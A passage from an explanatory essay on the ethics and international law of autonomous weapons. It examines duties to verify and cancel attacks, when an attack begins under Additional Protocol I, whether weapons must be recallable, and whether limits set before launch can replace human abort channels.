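Delay matters a great deal to that comparison, since far more can change in six weeks than in 30 seconds. MacIntosh writes that the difference between a weapon that strikes within seconds and one that strikes after hours, days or years is "merely one of degree". That is true, but the result of his own calculation depends on how long the delay is. He seems to recognize this when he discusses landmines. He thinks the mistake is laying them without a plan to deactivate them, because their users can predict that they will have to reconsider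 their decision when the war ends, if not before. The same reasoning counts against a submarine that will keep hunting for six weeks in a war that could end in three.

Orwell's case is harder to classify. A commander can foresee that some targets will look pitiable and take pity into account at launch, but cannot foresee this particular man or how it will feel to look at him. MacIntosh discusses a similar point, which he attributes to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that people can learn something about morality by acting. Someone who planned a killing may find that they cannot face it, and conclude that any death is worse than they had thought. Their judgement may have improved even though they have learned no new fact about the target.

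MacIntosh agrees that people learn from some actions in this way and that those actions should stay open to revision, unless the machine can learn from them too. People learn little from other actions, for instance when they already know the horror of killing. He adds that the mere possibility of learning something cannot be a reason to wait, because then nobody could ever act. People can also learn afterwards by studying film of the attack or talking to witnesses and victims' relatives. Such lessons may well improve the next decision, but they would have come too late to help the man on the parapet.

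### The duty to exercise discretion

The legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* that a person cannot settle a decision to kill at launch. They base this on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016) summarized the argument for government experts in Geneva.

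Lieblich argues that most modern wars are between states and armed groups, often in places without a functioning government. In these wars, an advanced army has power over individual civilians much as officials do, so it should accept some of the same duties. In particular, an official with discretion must consider each case and must not "fetter" that discretion by deciding in advance how to use it.

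Lieblich gives two reasons for this duty. First, officials owe people the respect of considering their particular circumstances. Second, because the world is complicated, decisions turn out better in the long run if officials can keep adjusting them, even if a fixed rule works well in one instance. He concludes that in war, people must exercise discretion up to the last moment before they pull the trigger, so a programmer's or commander's earlier judgement is not enough.

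One objection is that nobody can change their mind after firing a bullet either. Lieblich replies that the time between firing and impact is so short that a relevant change is highly unlikely, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate for long periods. He adds that bullets and shells only follow physical laws and do not appear to exercise judgement. His first reply makes the argument depend on delay, which has consequences he does not pursue. A cruise missile that nobody can recall may also fly for two hours after the last human decision, but an automatic gun that fires five seconds after activation leaves hardly any time for circumstances to change. If delay is what makes binding discretion wrong, the missile is harder to defend than the gun, even though only the gun is autonomous.

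Critics can also reply that armies bind soldiers' discretion all the time. An order is meant to settle a question so that soldiers don't reopen it. A platoon ordered to fire on a hill at six is not supposed to debate the attack at one minute to six. Lieblich could answer that the soldiers would still notice if children had walked onto the hill.

Administrative law offers a middle way. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a British case that Lieblich cites, a ministry had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, as long as officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The equivalent for a weapon would be a target profile fixed before launch and a supervisor who can receive new information and abort the attack. Lieblich wants more than this, because he thinks people should make the final targeting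 decisions. But this arrangement follows from the principle he relies on, and it would still rule out most long flights by weapons that have no receiver.

Lieblich's argument is weaker when only enemy soldiers are at risk, since an army doesn't govern the army it is fighting. He says only that the duty "might" extend to them. The usual moral reason for attacking soldiers is that they are presumed to be a threat, so he thinks somebody must keep enough discretion to notice when a particular soldier isn't one. He also cites scholars who argue that soldiers should capture enemies instead of killing them where possible. If they are right, sparing a helpless soldier may sometimes be a duty as well as a kindness, and a weapon that cannot do so is harder to justify than Leveringhaus supposes.

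### Can a soldier pass on the privilege to kill?

Leveringhaus accepts that killing a combatant with an autonomous weapon breaks no obligation to that combatant. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins disagree in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They think it violates a "martial contract" between soldiers on opposing sides.

This contract, which nobody signs, is a model of why soldiers may kill one another without wronging one another. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones such as another country's army. Soldiers who enlist can therefore be thought of as giving up their right not to be attacked, but only against enemy combatants who follow the rules. In return, they gain permission to attack those combatants.

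According to Skerker and colleagues, a person can give up a right in this way only to someone capable of having duties. Having duties requires understanding moral rules as moral and appreciating the value of human life. They think a machine can do neither, because it has no life of its own to value and no sense that it will die. Soldiers therefore cannot have given a machine permission to attack them.

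An enemy officer cannot transfer the permission either. Skerker and colleagues compare the officer to a tax accountant, who may read a client's financial documents but may not send them to another firm. So an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon against soldiers wrongs them, even if the weapon follows every rule.

Skerker and colleagues' argument does not depend on whether anyone can call off the strike. They contrast the autonomous weapon with a missile officer on a submarine, who is far away and never sees the effects of the attack. The officer still has the privilege to kill, having made the targeting decision and being able to grapple with how serious it is. On this view, a missile that a person has aimed is acceptable even if nobody can recall it, while a sophisticated autonomous weapon is objectionable even if it strikes two seconds after activation. A power to abort would help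 only if using it, or choosing not to, made the supervisor the one who targets the enemy.

The simplest reply is that the officer who launches an autonomous weapon is the one who kills, so nothing is transferred to the machine. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), considers it incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow thinks these weapons disrespect the enemy, but he concedes in *Robots and respect* that the strongest version of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing.

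Skerker and colleagues respond that soldiers have their moral relationship with the people who decide to use weapons, not the people who design them. Otherwise, they say, a retired engineer could be a legitimate target for having designed an aircraft 30 years earlier. This answers the suggestion that the designers do the killing, but it also seems to support the opposing view, because an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has decided to use it and so should already have the enemy's permission.

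Skerker and colleagues also consider a dilemma. If the weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only a tool, and the person using it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, perhaps it is a moral agent to which soldiers can give permission. They accept the first half, so their objection probably does not apply to a drone that only homes in on radar signals. They reject the second half because a machine could follow the rules better than soldiers without being able to make moral judgements. It could do so by making fewer factual errors, such as taking a camera for a gun, and fewer practical ones, such as reacting too slowly.

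This is a good reply to the dilemma, but it makes the contract harder to defend. The contract is justified partly because it benefits soldiers on both sides, letting them serve their countries while protecting them from needless violence. If a machine recognized surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do and killed fewer people by mistake, soldiers might prefer to face the machine. Skerker and colleagues would say that soldiers still could not give it permission, however much safer it made them. They leave open whether principled objections like theirs should outweigh such benefits, and offer the contract mainly to explain why many people find killing by machine repugnant.

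## When does the attack begin in law, and must it remain possible to cancel it?

Additional Protocol I obliges people to call off an attack once they discover that it would be unlawful, even if it has already begun. Nobody has a legal duty to spare a lawful target out of pity. When an autonomous weapon flies for hours before it finds a target, lawyers disagree about when the attack begins, and so about what the people who launched it must do in the meantime. They also disagree about whether states must design such weapons so that somebody can stop them.

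### What Articles 49 and 57 require

Under Article 49, any act of violence against an adversary counts as an attack, even if its purpose is defensive. Most of the rules that protect civilians during fighting apply only to attacks, but the definition doesn't specify when an attack starts. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, which is over in about a second.

Article 57 lists the precautions, which apply at different stages.

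| Provision | What people must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects | Throughout all military operations, including movements before combat |
| Article 57(2)(a) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive harm | While planning or deciding on an attack |
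| Article 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive | Until it is too late to stop |

One reason the drafters dealt separately with the people who launch an attack is that time can pass between planning and launch. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites a 1973 commentary on the draft treaty. The commentary explains that the planners' observations might prove partly wrong, and that circumstances might have changed profoundly since they made them.

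The duty to cancel an attack arises only when a problem "becomes apparent", so it depends on what people know. Once that happens, the attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" under the treaty, without qualification. The ICRC's version of the rule is softer and requires people to do "everything feasible" to cancel. Because nobody can recall a shell after firing it, the two versions probably have the same effect in practice.

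The United States has not joined the Protocol. However, *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a defence of autonomous weapons by two lawyers at the US Naval War College, treats Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Protocol.

Article 41 protects soldiers who surrender, although Article 57(2)(b) does not mention them. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances should recognize, as *hors de combat*. A crew that sees its target surrender must therefore stop the attack if it can.

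### Who has to act, and how much they have to do

Article 57(2)(a) binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically fulfil these duties. Most states now read the words more broadly. The British military manual, which Sari quotes, extends them to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", as long as the soldiers have some discretion in how they attack. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, adds that the words cover anyone who orders an autonomous weapon into battle. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify whom it binds, and lawyers usually read it as also binding the people who carry out the attack.

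The person responsible for cancelling an attack may change during a long flight. The commander who ordered the launch at noon may be asleep at five, when a duty officer receives a report of civilians near the target. The duty officer must cancel the attack if there is a way to do so. If the weapon has no receiver, nobody can intervene after launch, and the precautions depend entirely on the people who chose to use it.

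"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Military considerations include the danger to soldiers who would have to gather more information and competing demands on reconnaissance aircraft. The negotiators rejected an absolute duty to "ensure" that targets are military because they thought it unrealistic. An attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target and still hits civilians has therefore not broken the verification rule.

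Attackers also can't escape the duty to cancel by not watching the target. The ICRC says they must keep their information up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. In the earlier fuel depot example, the crew learned of the refugees five minutes after the strike. If they had left a spare drone on the ground that could have watched the depot, the late report would be a poor excuse.

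### When the attack starts

An attack could begin in law at several points. A 2021 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Sari cites, suggests that people may come into direct danger when the weapon is activated, when it identifies them as a potential target, or when it selects them for a strike. The duty to cancel covers the whole flight if the attack starts at activation, but may apply only for the last few seconds if it starts at selection.

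The ICRC counts each instance in which the weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack, but holds that all of these attacks begin when the user activates the weapon. Its main reason is that the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they have to do this before activation because the weapon needs no human input afterwards. The ICRC also points to a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine rather than when somebody steps on it.

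When activating the weapon, the user must therefore satisfy themselves that every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits, such as a small area and a short period.

Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues that activation is the wrong moment for most of these judgements. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean the particular people or objects they will strike, not a category such as enemy radars. He supports this with military manuals and court judgments. For example, when an international tribunal considered the 1991 shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, it asked whether credible intelligence supported attacking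 the specific target and found that none did. It did not accept a general assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed those checks. The user of a weapon that finds its own targets can decide before launch that a certain kind of radar is a military objective, but can't complete the last task then because no particular radar has been selected. The duty to verify therefore continues after activation and ends only when the weapon or a person has identified the actual target.

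### A six-hour patrol against radars

Suppose a force activates a loitering munition at noon over an area of 400 square kilometres, to protect an air raid that will end at 15:00. The munition stores the signal patterns of three kinds of military radar and will attack any radar that matches them until 18:00. Most of the area is farmland, with a town on its eastern edge. At 15:30 the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a block of flats in the town. The radar starts to transmit at 16:00, and a minute later the munition hits it and kills 12 people in the flats.

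In the ICRC's view, this attack began at noon, and the user should have considered such a strike then. Military radars are usually lawful targets, so the difficult question is how many civilians might be near one. The enemy could easily drive a mobile radar into the town within six hours. The ICRC allows the user to count what each strike contributes to a larger coordinated attack, but the larger attack must have defined limits. Once the raid's aircraft have gone home, destroying one more radar achieves less, and so justifies less civilian harm. The user should have excluded the town, set the munition to switch off at 15:00, or not used it.

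The attack began at noon, so the duty to cancel it also applies throughout the patrol. If a reconnaissance aircraft photographs the radar beside the flats at 15:35, the user has 25 minutes before the radar transmits, and must recall or divert the munition if possible.

On Sari's view, the user had completed only part of the targeting at noon, by deciding that these three kinds of radar were military objectives and how closely a signal had to match the stored patterns. At 16:00 the munition detected a signal, checked it against those patterns and identified a particular radar. Until then there was no specific target whose military value anyone could weigh against the lives of the people in the flats.

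Sari gives three ways to carry out that last assessment. The munition can send its sensor data to a person, who decides, but this takes time. Software can make the assessment, but he reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI can't apply it adequately. Or the munition can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which avoids the difficult judgement but makes the weapon much less useful. A munition that senses only radar signals can't detect the flats, so it would need another sensor or a map of places to avoid.

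So on both views, nobody should have let this munition attack radars in the town. The views differ more when nobody could have foreseen the change. Suppose displaced families camp at 14:00 beside a permanent radar station in the farmland, far from any road, and nobody on the attacking side finds out. On the ICRC's view, the user may have done everything required at noon, and the duty to cancel never arose because the problem never became apparent. On Sari's view, somebody or something still had to assess the expected civilian harm once the munition had selected that radar. He stresses that the people who launched it remain bound by duties that arise after activation. His view therefore leaves more of the assessment to machines than the ICRC's does, but it makes it harder to justify a weapon that nobody can contact and that cannot check its surroundings.

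### Which view is better

Sari's main objection to the ICRC's position is that, taken strictly, it would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. If only people may make the legal assessments, they must finish making them before activating the weapon. But they can't finish verifying a target the weapon hasn't found yet. Lieblich and Benvenisti reach the same conclusion through their argument about discretion and accept it, but the ICRC doesn't, because it wants to permit some autonomous weapons under strict limits.

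The ICRC could reply that Article 57 only requires what is feasible, and that a user who checks the kind of target, the area and the period may have done all the verification possible with such a weapon. This is reasonable for a weapon that targets warships in an empty stretch of ocean. But the ICRC also says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If an available remotely piloted drone would have let someone look at the radar before attacking, that check was feasible. The ICRC's position is consistent, but it permits fewer weapons than it first appears to.

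Sari's argument also has a gap, because it covers verifying targets but not the duty to cancel an attack. Someone who agreed with him might go further and say that the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target. On that view, there was no attack to cancel during the first four hours of the patrol, and Article 57(2)(b) applied for at most a minute.

The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) would partly fill this gap, because it covers military operations in general. Jensen cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, whose experts agreed unanimously that constant care requires awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. A crew that ignored the photograph of the radar beside the flats would therefore breach this duty even if no attack had begun. But the duty is vaguer than a requirement to cancel the attack, so a breach would be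 harder to prove.

The two views can be combined, because an attack can begin at activation even if the duty to verify continues until the strike. Article 49 does not require people to finish every precaution before an attack begins, and a duty to cancel attacks already under way would make little sense if it did. On this reading, the people who launched the munition must make the best assessment they can at noon, stop the attack if they learn it has become unlawful, and make sure someone or something checks the actual target.

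Sources disagree about whether that check can be left to a machine. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out. He thinks the standard should be the best possible application of the law, whether by people or machines. The ICRC holds instead that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful and cannot delegate this to "machine processes". Sari agrees with Jensen about the wording of the verification rule, but adds that if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, they generally have to take part.

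A machine's check may be limited. According to Sari, the Harpy automatically aborts its dive if the radar stops transmitting. This cancels the attack without human involvement, but it responds only to the radar signal, so the Harpy would not abort because families had camped beside a radar that was still transmitting.

### How long an assessment stays valid

Lawyers have not agreed on how long an assessment made at launch remains valid. The SIPRI report left open how far in advance people may make an assessment, how long it stays valid after activation, and whether they must keep it up to date while the weapon is active.

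Military manuals give part of an answer for ordinary targets. The British manual requires commanders to review target lists constantly as new information arrives. Sari reports that the Danish and Norwegian manuals explicitly say that putting a person or object on an approved list isn't enough, because the intelligence must still be current when the attack takes place. None of the three manuals sets a time limit in hours.

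Schmitt and Thurnher treat the question as one of reasonableness. The more time has passed since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally is to use the weapon. They give the example of a weapon programmed with a study of when civilians are usually present in an area. If people change their habits, the weapon will attack based on an outdated study.

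This approach is sensible, but a single assessment contains several judgements, and some go out of date faster than others. Five hours into the patrol, the judgement that a certain kind of signal comes from a military radar is probably as good as it was at noon, but the judgement that no civilians are near any of the radars may be worthless. A fixed limit of, say, two hours would be too strict for the first judgement and perhaps too generous for the second.

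A radio link helps here even if nobody uses it to abort. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that crews will be able to adjust some weapons during a mission, for instance by making them more cautious after reports of displaced civilians. Each adjustment lets a person make a new assessment. They note that launch will probably be the last opportunity to do this under water or under heavy jamming. A commander who knows this beforehand has to make a judgement that will hold for the whole mission.

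### Does the law require weapons that people can call off?

Article 57(2)(b) requires people to cancel an attack in certain circumstances, but it doesn't expressly require states to give them the means to do so. The simplest reading is therefore that people must cancel if they can, and that a weapon isn't unlawful merely because it has no receiver. Armed forces have long used weapons that nobody can recall after firing, including bullets, shells and most torpedoes, and few lawyers would say that using them violates Article 57.

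Other treaties support this reading, because states have written detailed design rules when they wanted them. For example, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, each submunition can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Such provisions would seem less necessary if general law already required weapons to have a means of stopping. This evidence isn't conclusive, since treaties often spell out what a more general duty already implies.

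The main argument for a duty to design weapons so that an attack can be cancelled is that a state could otherwise avoid the duty to cancel too easily. It could leave out the receiver, and then nobody could be at fault for failing to send a command. This matters little for a shell that is in the air for a minute, but for a submarine at sea for six weeks, it would remove a protection that might have applied on any day of the voyage.

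The ICRC comes close to asserting such a duty. It says designers need to make autonomous weapons so that users can monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time to cancel an attack when the law requires it. But it also allows weapons without this feature if they can destroy or neutralize themselves and have a backup that makes them stop functioning when they no longer serve their military purpose. A weapon could meet those conditions and still attack the families beside the radar, because it would still be serving its military purpose at the time.

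The ICRC's proposal for a new treaty is also qualified, since it would require the ability to supervise and deactivate weapons only "to the maximum extent feasible". The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which design requirements follow from existing law, and it wants a treaty partly to settle such disagreements.

Governments have taken different positions in Geneva on human control over weapons. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany have said the law requires some human control over how weapons select and attack targets. Britain has argued that people control a weapon through many safeguards during its development and use, and that direct involvement in its every action may be neither practical nor desirable. In 2019 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that human control can be a useful way to follow the law but should not be "an end in itself". According to Sari,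 the negotiators' draft of June 2026 called for appropriate human judgement and control but specified that this did not mean constant direct control. Several delegations objected that the idea was vague and did not clearly reflect existing law.

A better legal basis for requiring an abort channel is the duty to choose weapons that minimize civilian harm. This duty applies to each attack, not to the design of weapons in general. The ICRC says it may sometimes oblige an attacker with several autonomous weapons available to choose one that allows rapid deactivation. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, reach a similar conclusion. They consider it unlawful to use an autonomous weapon in a particular attack if a human-controlled one would probably cause less civilian harm and would not reduce the chance of success or put its operator at significant risk.

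How Schmitt and Thurnher's test applies then depends largely on what counts as reducing the chance of success. Suppose jamming leaves a munition with an abort channel a 70% chance of destroying its target, while one that needs no radio has a 90% chance. On a strict reading of the test, the attacker may use the munition that needs no radio, however many civilians are nearby, as long as the expected harm is not excessive. The attacker could instead fire two munitions with abort channels. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. But if the same jammer stops both, firing two does not raise the chance of success. Jamming can therefore make the safer option, a munition that can be called off, infeasible in law as well as in practice.

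This duty also has little effect when a state owns only weapons that nobody can call off. Its commanders cannot choose a weapon they don't have, and a state could buy cheap munitions and then say that nothing better was available. Sari mentions a possible answer from the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who argues that the rules on precautions require states to develop the ability to gather information about targets, as far as they can afford to. The same reasoning could apply to abort channels, especially where a receiver would add very little to the price.

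Article 36 also requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could approve an anti-ship weapon that has no receiver because it has lawful uses in mid-ocean, but they might restrict it from use near a busy port.

Existing law therefore probably doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be cancellable. But a weapon that can't be cancelled is harder to use lawfully when civilians may be nearby, the delay is long, and a weapon that people can call off would do the job equally well. Even if using it breaks a rule on precautions, that is not automatically a war crime.

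### Precautions when nobody is aboard

What is feasible depends partly on who would be in danger. Sparrow and Lucas therefore argued that an uncrewed submarine may have to surface or use active sonar when a crewed one would not. The same reasoning applies to drones, which have no pilot on board.

Schmitt and Thurnher include the survival of the weapon itself among the military considerations that determine which precautions are feasible in law. In their example, sending a reconnaissance drone to help identify a target isn't feasible if the risk to the drone outweighs the improvement in identification, perhaps because commanders need the drone for more valuable targets or for operations where it could spare more civilians.

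Sparrow and Lucas's test is what a reasonable attacker would do, so the loss of a machine doesn't automatically outweigh the risk to civilians. Suppose a second look carries a 20% chance of losing a $30,000 drone. The expected cost is $6,000, and a reasonable attacker could hardly refuse to spend that to find out whether a family is standing beside the target. For a $100 million submarine, the same risk has an expected cost of $20 million, and a navy with only four submarines would lose a quarter of its fleet if that one were lost. Their argument is therefore most persuasive for cheap drones, although they made it about submarines.

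An attacker who loses the machine loses the money it cost, and the attack may also fail. The attacker may count any deaths the failure would cause as a reason not to look, just as a navy may count the sailors its submarine is protecting.

An attacker cannot, however, set aside a feasible precaution by appealing to military necessity in general. Schmitt and Thurnher describe military necessity as a principle underlying the whole law of war, not a separate rule. It is already built into the law through words such as "feasible" and "excessive". A navy that wants its submarine to stay silent therefore has to explain why transmitting or surfacing was not practicable on that mission. Saying that the submarine works better out of contact would not be enough if the only thing at risk was an inexpensive machine.

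## Can limits set before launch replace the ability to abort?

People who cannot communicate with a weapon after launch can decide beforehand how long it may search, where it may search, what it may search for, and how many times it may strike. They can also build it to switch itself off and give it instructions for events they expect. Such limits can prevent many wrong strikes, but they do not let anyone respond to unforeseen changes.

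### What each limit does

Suppose a force sends out a drone that has no receiver to bomb military trucks behind enemy lines. The drone carries eight small bombs.

A time limit is the easiest limit to enforce, because it needs only a clock, which an enemy cannot jam. Cutting the search from six hours to one leaves a sixth of the time for soldiers to surrender, families to arrive or governments to agree on a ceasefire. A shorter search lowers the risk from every kind of change, including unforeseen ones, but it does not help if a change happens within that hour.

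An area limit keeps the drone away from places where its users know there are civilians and reduces how many civilian vehicles the drone meets. Suppose civilian trucks that resemble military ones enter each square kilometre once every 20 hours on average, and the software mistakes 2% of them for military trucks. A drone that watches 100 square kilometres for six hours meets about 30 of these trucks and makes 0.6 mistaken matches on average. If it watches 20 square kilometres for one hour, it meets about one truck and makes 0.02 mistaken matches.

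But if military trucks turn up just as evenly, the drone also finds only a thirtieth as many of them, so the same share of its strikes are wrong. An area limit lowers that share only if its users pick a place with many military trucks and few civilian ones, such as the road to an ammunition dump.

The drone must also be able to determine its position accurately. If jamming of satellite navigation can put it up to two kilometres off course, a safe boundary has to lie two kilometres inside the edge of the permitted area. A square area of 100 square kilometres then shrinks to 36.

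Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that a Swedish drone had chosen its own target and bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn. How much control such a map gives depends on what is inside its boundary. The person who draws it has nearly chosen the target if the boundary is tight around an enemy depot, but has left most of the choice to the drone if it surrounds a whole town.

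A narrower target profile can lower the share of strikes that are wrong. If the software requires a closer match, it might mistake 0.4% of civilian trucks for military ones instead of 2%, and recognize 60% of military trucks instead of 90%. Wrong strikes then fall by four-fifths and justified ones by a third. A closer match doesn't help if the drone identifies the vehicle correctly but the vehicle's use has changed. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to civilian use.

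A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage from a repeated mistake, although it does not make the first strike any safer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a farming cooperative in the area uses the same model of truck as the army, in which case the drone would hit only the cooperative's trucks. Without a cap, it would destroy eight of them. With a cap of two, it would destroy two and fly home, where someone might notice the mistake in its recordings. The cap has to apply to the whole operation, since 50 drones with a cap of one strike each can still make 50 strikes.

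Self-deactivation is meant to keep weapons from staying active after they have served their purpose. A weapon can destroy itself, use a mechanism that makes it safe, or depend on a part that runs out, usually a battery. The battery is a useful backup because it runs out without any mechanism having to work at the right moment.

The 1996 treaty on land mines limits how many anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may remain active. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still function after 120 days. Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could still be active after 30 days and up to ten after 120 days. If 10% fail to destroy themselves, the backup mechanism can fail in only about 1% of those mines, and the ones it disables still contain explosive.

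Finally, the users can write instructions for changes they foresee. They might tell the drone to break off if it detects people near the truck, to ignore vehicles with a red cross, or to stop at 18:00 because ceasefire talks will end then. An instruction works only if the users foresaw the change and the drone can detect it. For example, an instruction to stop when a ceasefire begins won't work if the drone can't detect that one has begun.

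### A change nobody foresaw

Suppose that half an hour into the flight, a chemical plant catches fire and the enemy army uses its trucks to evacuate a village. The drone can attack the trucks without breaking any of its limits, because they are military vehicles on the supply road and it still has half an hour and all eight bombs left. If its instructions mention people standing near a truck but not people hidden under the canvas cover, they won't prevent the attack. A person who heard about the fire on the radio would call it off at once.

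The users could have written a more cautious instruction, such as to attack only when everything looks normal. The drone might then break off because of the smoke, or because the trucks were driving away from the front, even though nobody had thought of a chemical fire. So advance limits can cover some events that the users didn't foresee. But the drone would also break off for harmless oddities, and an enemy who learns this can create them on purpose.

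Even a very cautious instruction can't help with changes that a camera can't detect, such as an armistice. To guard against those changes, the users can only shorten the flight, avoid the area or keep a way to contact the weapon.

### What sea mines show

The 1907 Hague convention requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour. The hour starts when the people who laid the mine lose control of it, not when it enters the water. A similar rule for drones would let a drone circle all day while its crew was in contact with it, and the hour would start when the link failed. A drone without a receiver is out of control from launch, so its whole flight would have to fit into the hour.

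This is in effect a lost-link rule with a deadline. It is a better model than a limit on total flight time because it restricts only the period when nobody can intervene.

The same convention requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to do so once they have missed. These rules protect ships only if navies install a disarming mechanism and it works. In March 2022, Turkish navy divers had to neutralise mines that had drifted across the Black Sea towards the Bosphorus.

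The convention also covers mines that stay where they are. A navy that stops watching its mines must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. When the war ends, each navy must tell the other side where it laid anchored mines off that side's coast, and must do its utmost to remove its own mines. The standard manual on naval warfare, which is not itself binding, adds a duty to record where mines are. Under these duties, a minefield may still outlast the reason for laying it, but people get the information they need to avoid or clear it.

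CAPTOR, an American moored mine, has limits on its targets, number of strikes, area and duration, all set in advance. It attacks only submarines, carries a single torpedo, stays in one place and stops working when its battery runs down. But a submarine sounds the same after an armistice as before it, so a CAPTOR that is still working could attack one after the armistice, and there is no radio link for calling off the attack.

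CAPTOR also shows how a precise rule can become outdated. The 1907 convention regulates mines that explode on contact, but CAPTOR listens for its target, so read literally, the convention's rules on mines do not cover it. The danger zone also extends beyond the mine's recorded position, because the torpedo can travel several kilometres from the mooring.

Records of where weapons were released are much less useful if the weapons move. An underwater drone that cruises at 5 knots can travel 222 kilometres in a day, so it could then be anywhere within a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres. Knowing the release point would hardly help a merchant ship. If the drone cannot leave a certain rectangle, the navy can help ships by announcing the boundaries.

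### When the war ends before the weapon stops

Leveringhaus asks how people who have given up control of an autonomous weapon can regain it. If no message can reach the weapon, they can either find and disable it or wait for it to stop.

Waiting for weapons to reach their time limits is tolerable if the limits are short, but the longest limit in use determines how quickly the fighting can end. If no weapon on either side can stay active for more than six hours, the two sides can announce a ceasefire eight hours ahead and no weapon will still be active when it begins. If one side has submarines that nobody can contact during their six-week patrols, the two sides must either delay the ceasefire for six weeks or accept that attacks may continue after it starts.

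Attacks after a ceasefire could also restart the war, because the side that loses a ship can't easily tell whether the enemy ordered the attack. A side with vessels at sea that it cannot recall could reduce this danger by disclosing in advance that they exist and where they operate. But it may be reluctant to do so while it still fears the ceasefire will fail.

A navy can regain control sooner if it makes permission to attack expire. For example, a submarine could rise towards the surface once a day to listen for a coded message that tells it to continue, and stop attacking if no message arrives. It would then remain dangerous for at most a day after a ceasefire, instead of six weeks. Jamming the daily message would also make the submarine stop, unlike jamming an abort command, which lets the attack go ahead.

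The submarine is easier to find near the surface, and an enemy can end its patrol by blocking the message. This arrangement also needs a receiver, so it is a slow way to abort an attack rather than a replacement for the ability to do so. It would suit a submarine much better than a drone that has to find and hit a truck within an hour.

### Advance control directives

The most developed case for setting limits before launch is Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). People supervise machines badly when events move too fast or too slowly. Nobody can stay alert for weeks while an underwater vehicle crosses an empty ocean. Devitt therefore proposes that commanders think carefully beforehand and record their decisions in an "advance control directive", a kind of contract about what the system may do in future situations.

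The name comes from advance care directives, in which people state what medical treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt proposes a long period of planning before the directive. Commanders would work with the system during development, training and exercises, and watch simulations at a speed people can follow. A simulation would slow down a defence against cyberattacks so that commanders could examine each decision, and speed up an undersea patrol so that weeks without incident passed quickly. If something later went wrong, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

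This should improve the limits, because someone who has watched 200 simulated patrols can probably think of more ways a patrol could go wrong than someone who has only read the manual. Diplomats have begun to do something similar. During the expert talks in Geneva in September 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute planned four workshops on scenarios in which forces might use autonomous weapons, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

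But simulations contain only what their designers put into them or what the software produces, so they make unforeseen events rarer without eliminating them. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and that whether these systems can be predictable enough is still an open question. She also leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to whoever writes each directive.

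The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a medical directive takes effect when its author can no longer decide. The commander of a submarine on patrol is awake and competent, and may be better informed than on the day of launch, but is out of contact. When patients can still decide, doctors follow their current wishes instead of the document. By analogy, a commander who has learned something new should be able to override the directive, which is an argument for an abort channel.

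Medical directives also rely on someone to interpret them. A common complaint about living wills is that they are too vague for the situation that arises, or describe a different one. A doctor or relative at the bedside can then ask what the patient would have wanted. Nobody at the target can interpret an autonomous weapon's limits in this way, so the limits set before launch have to be right as written.

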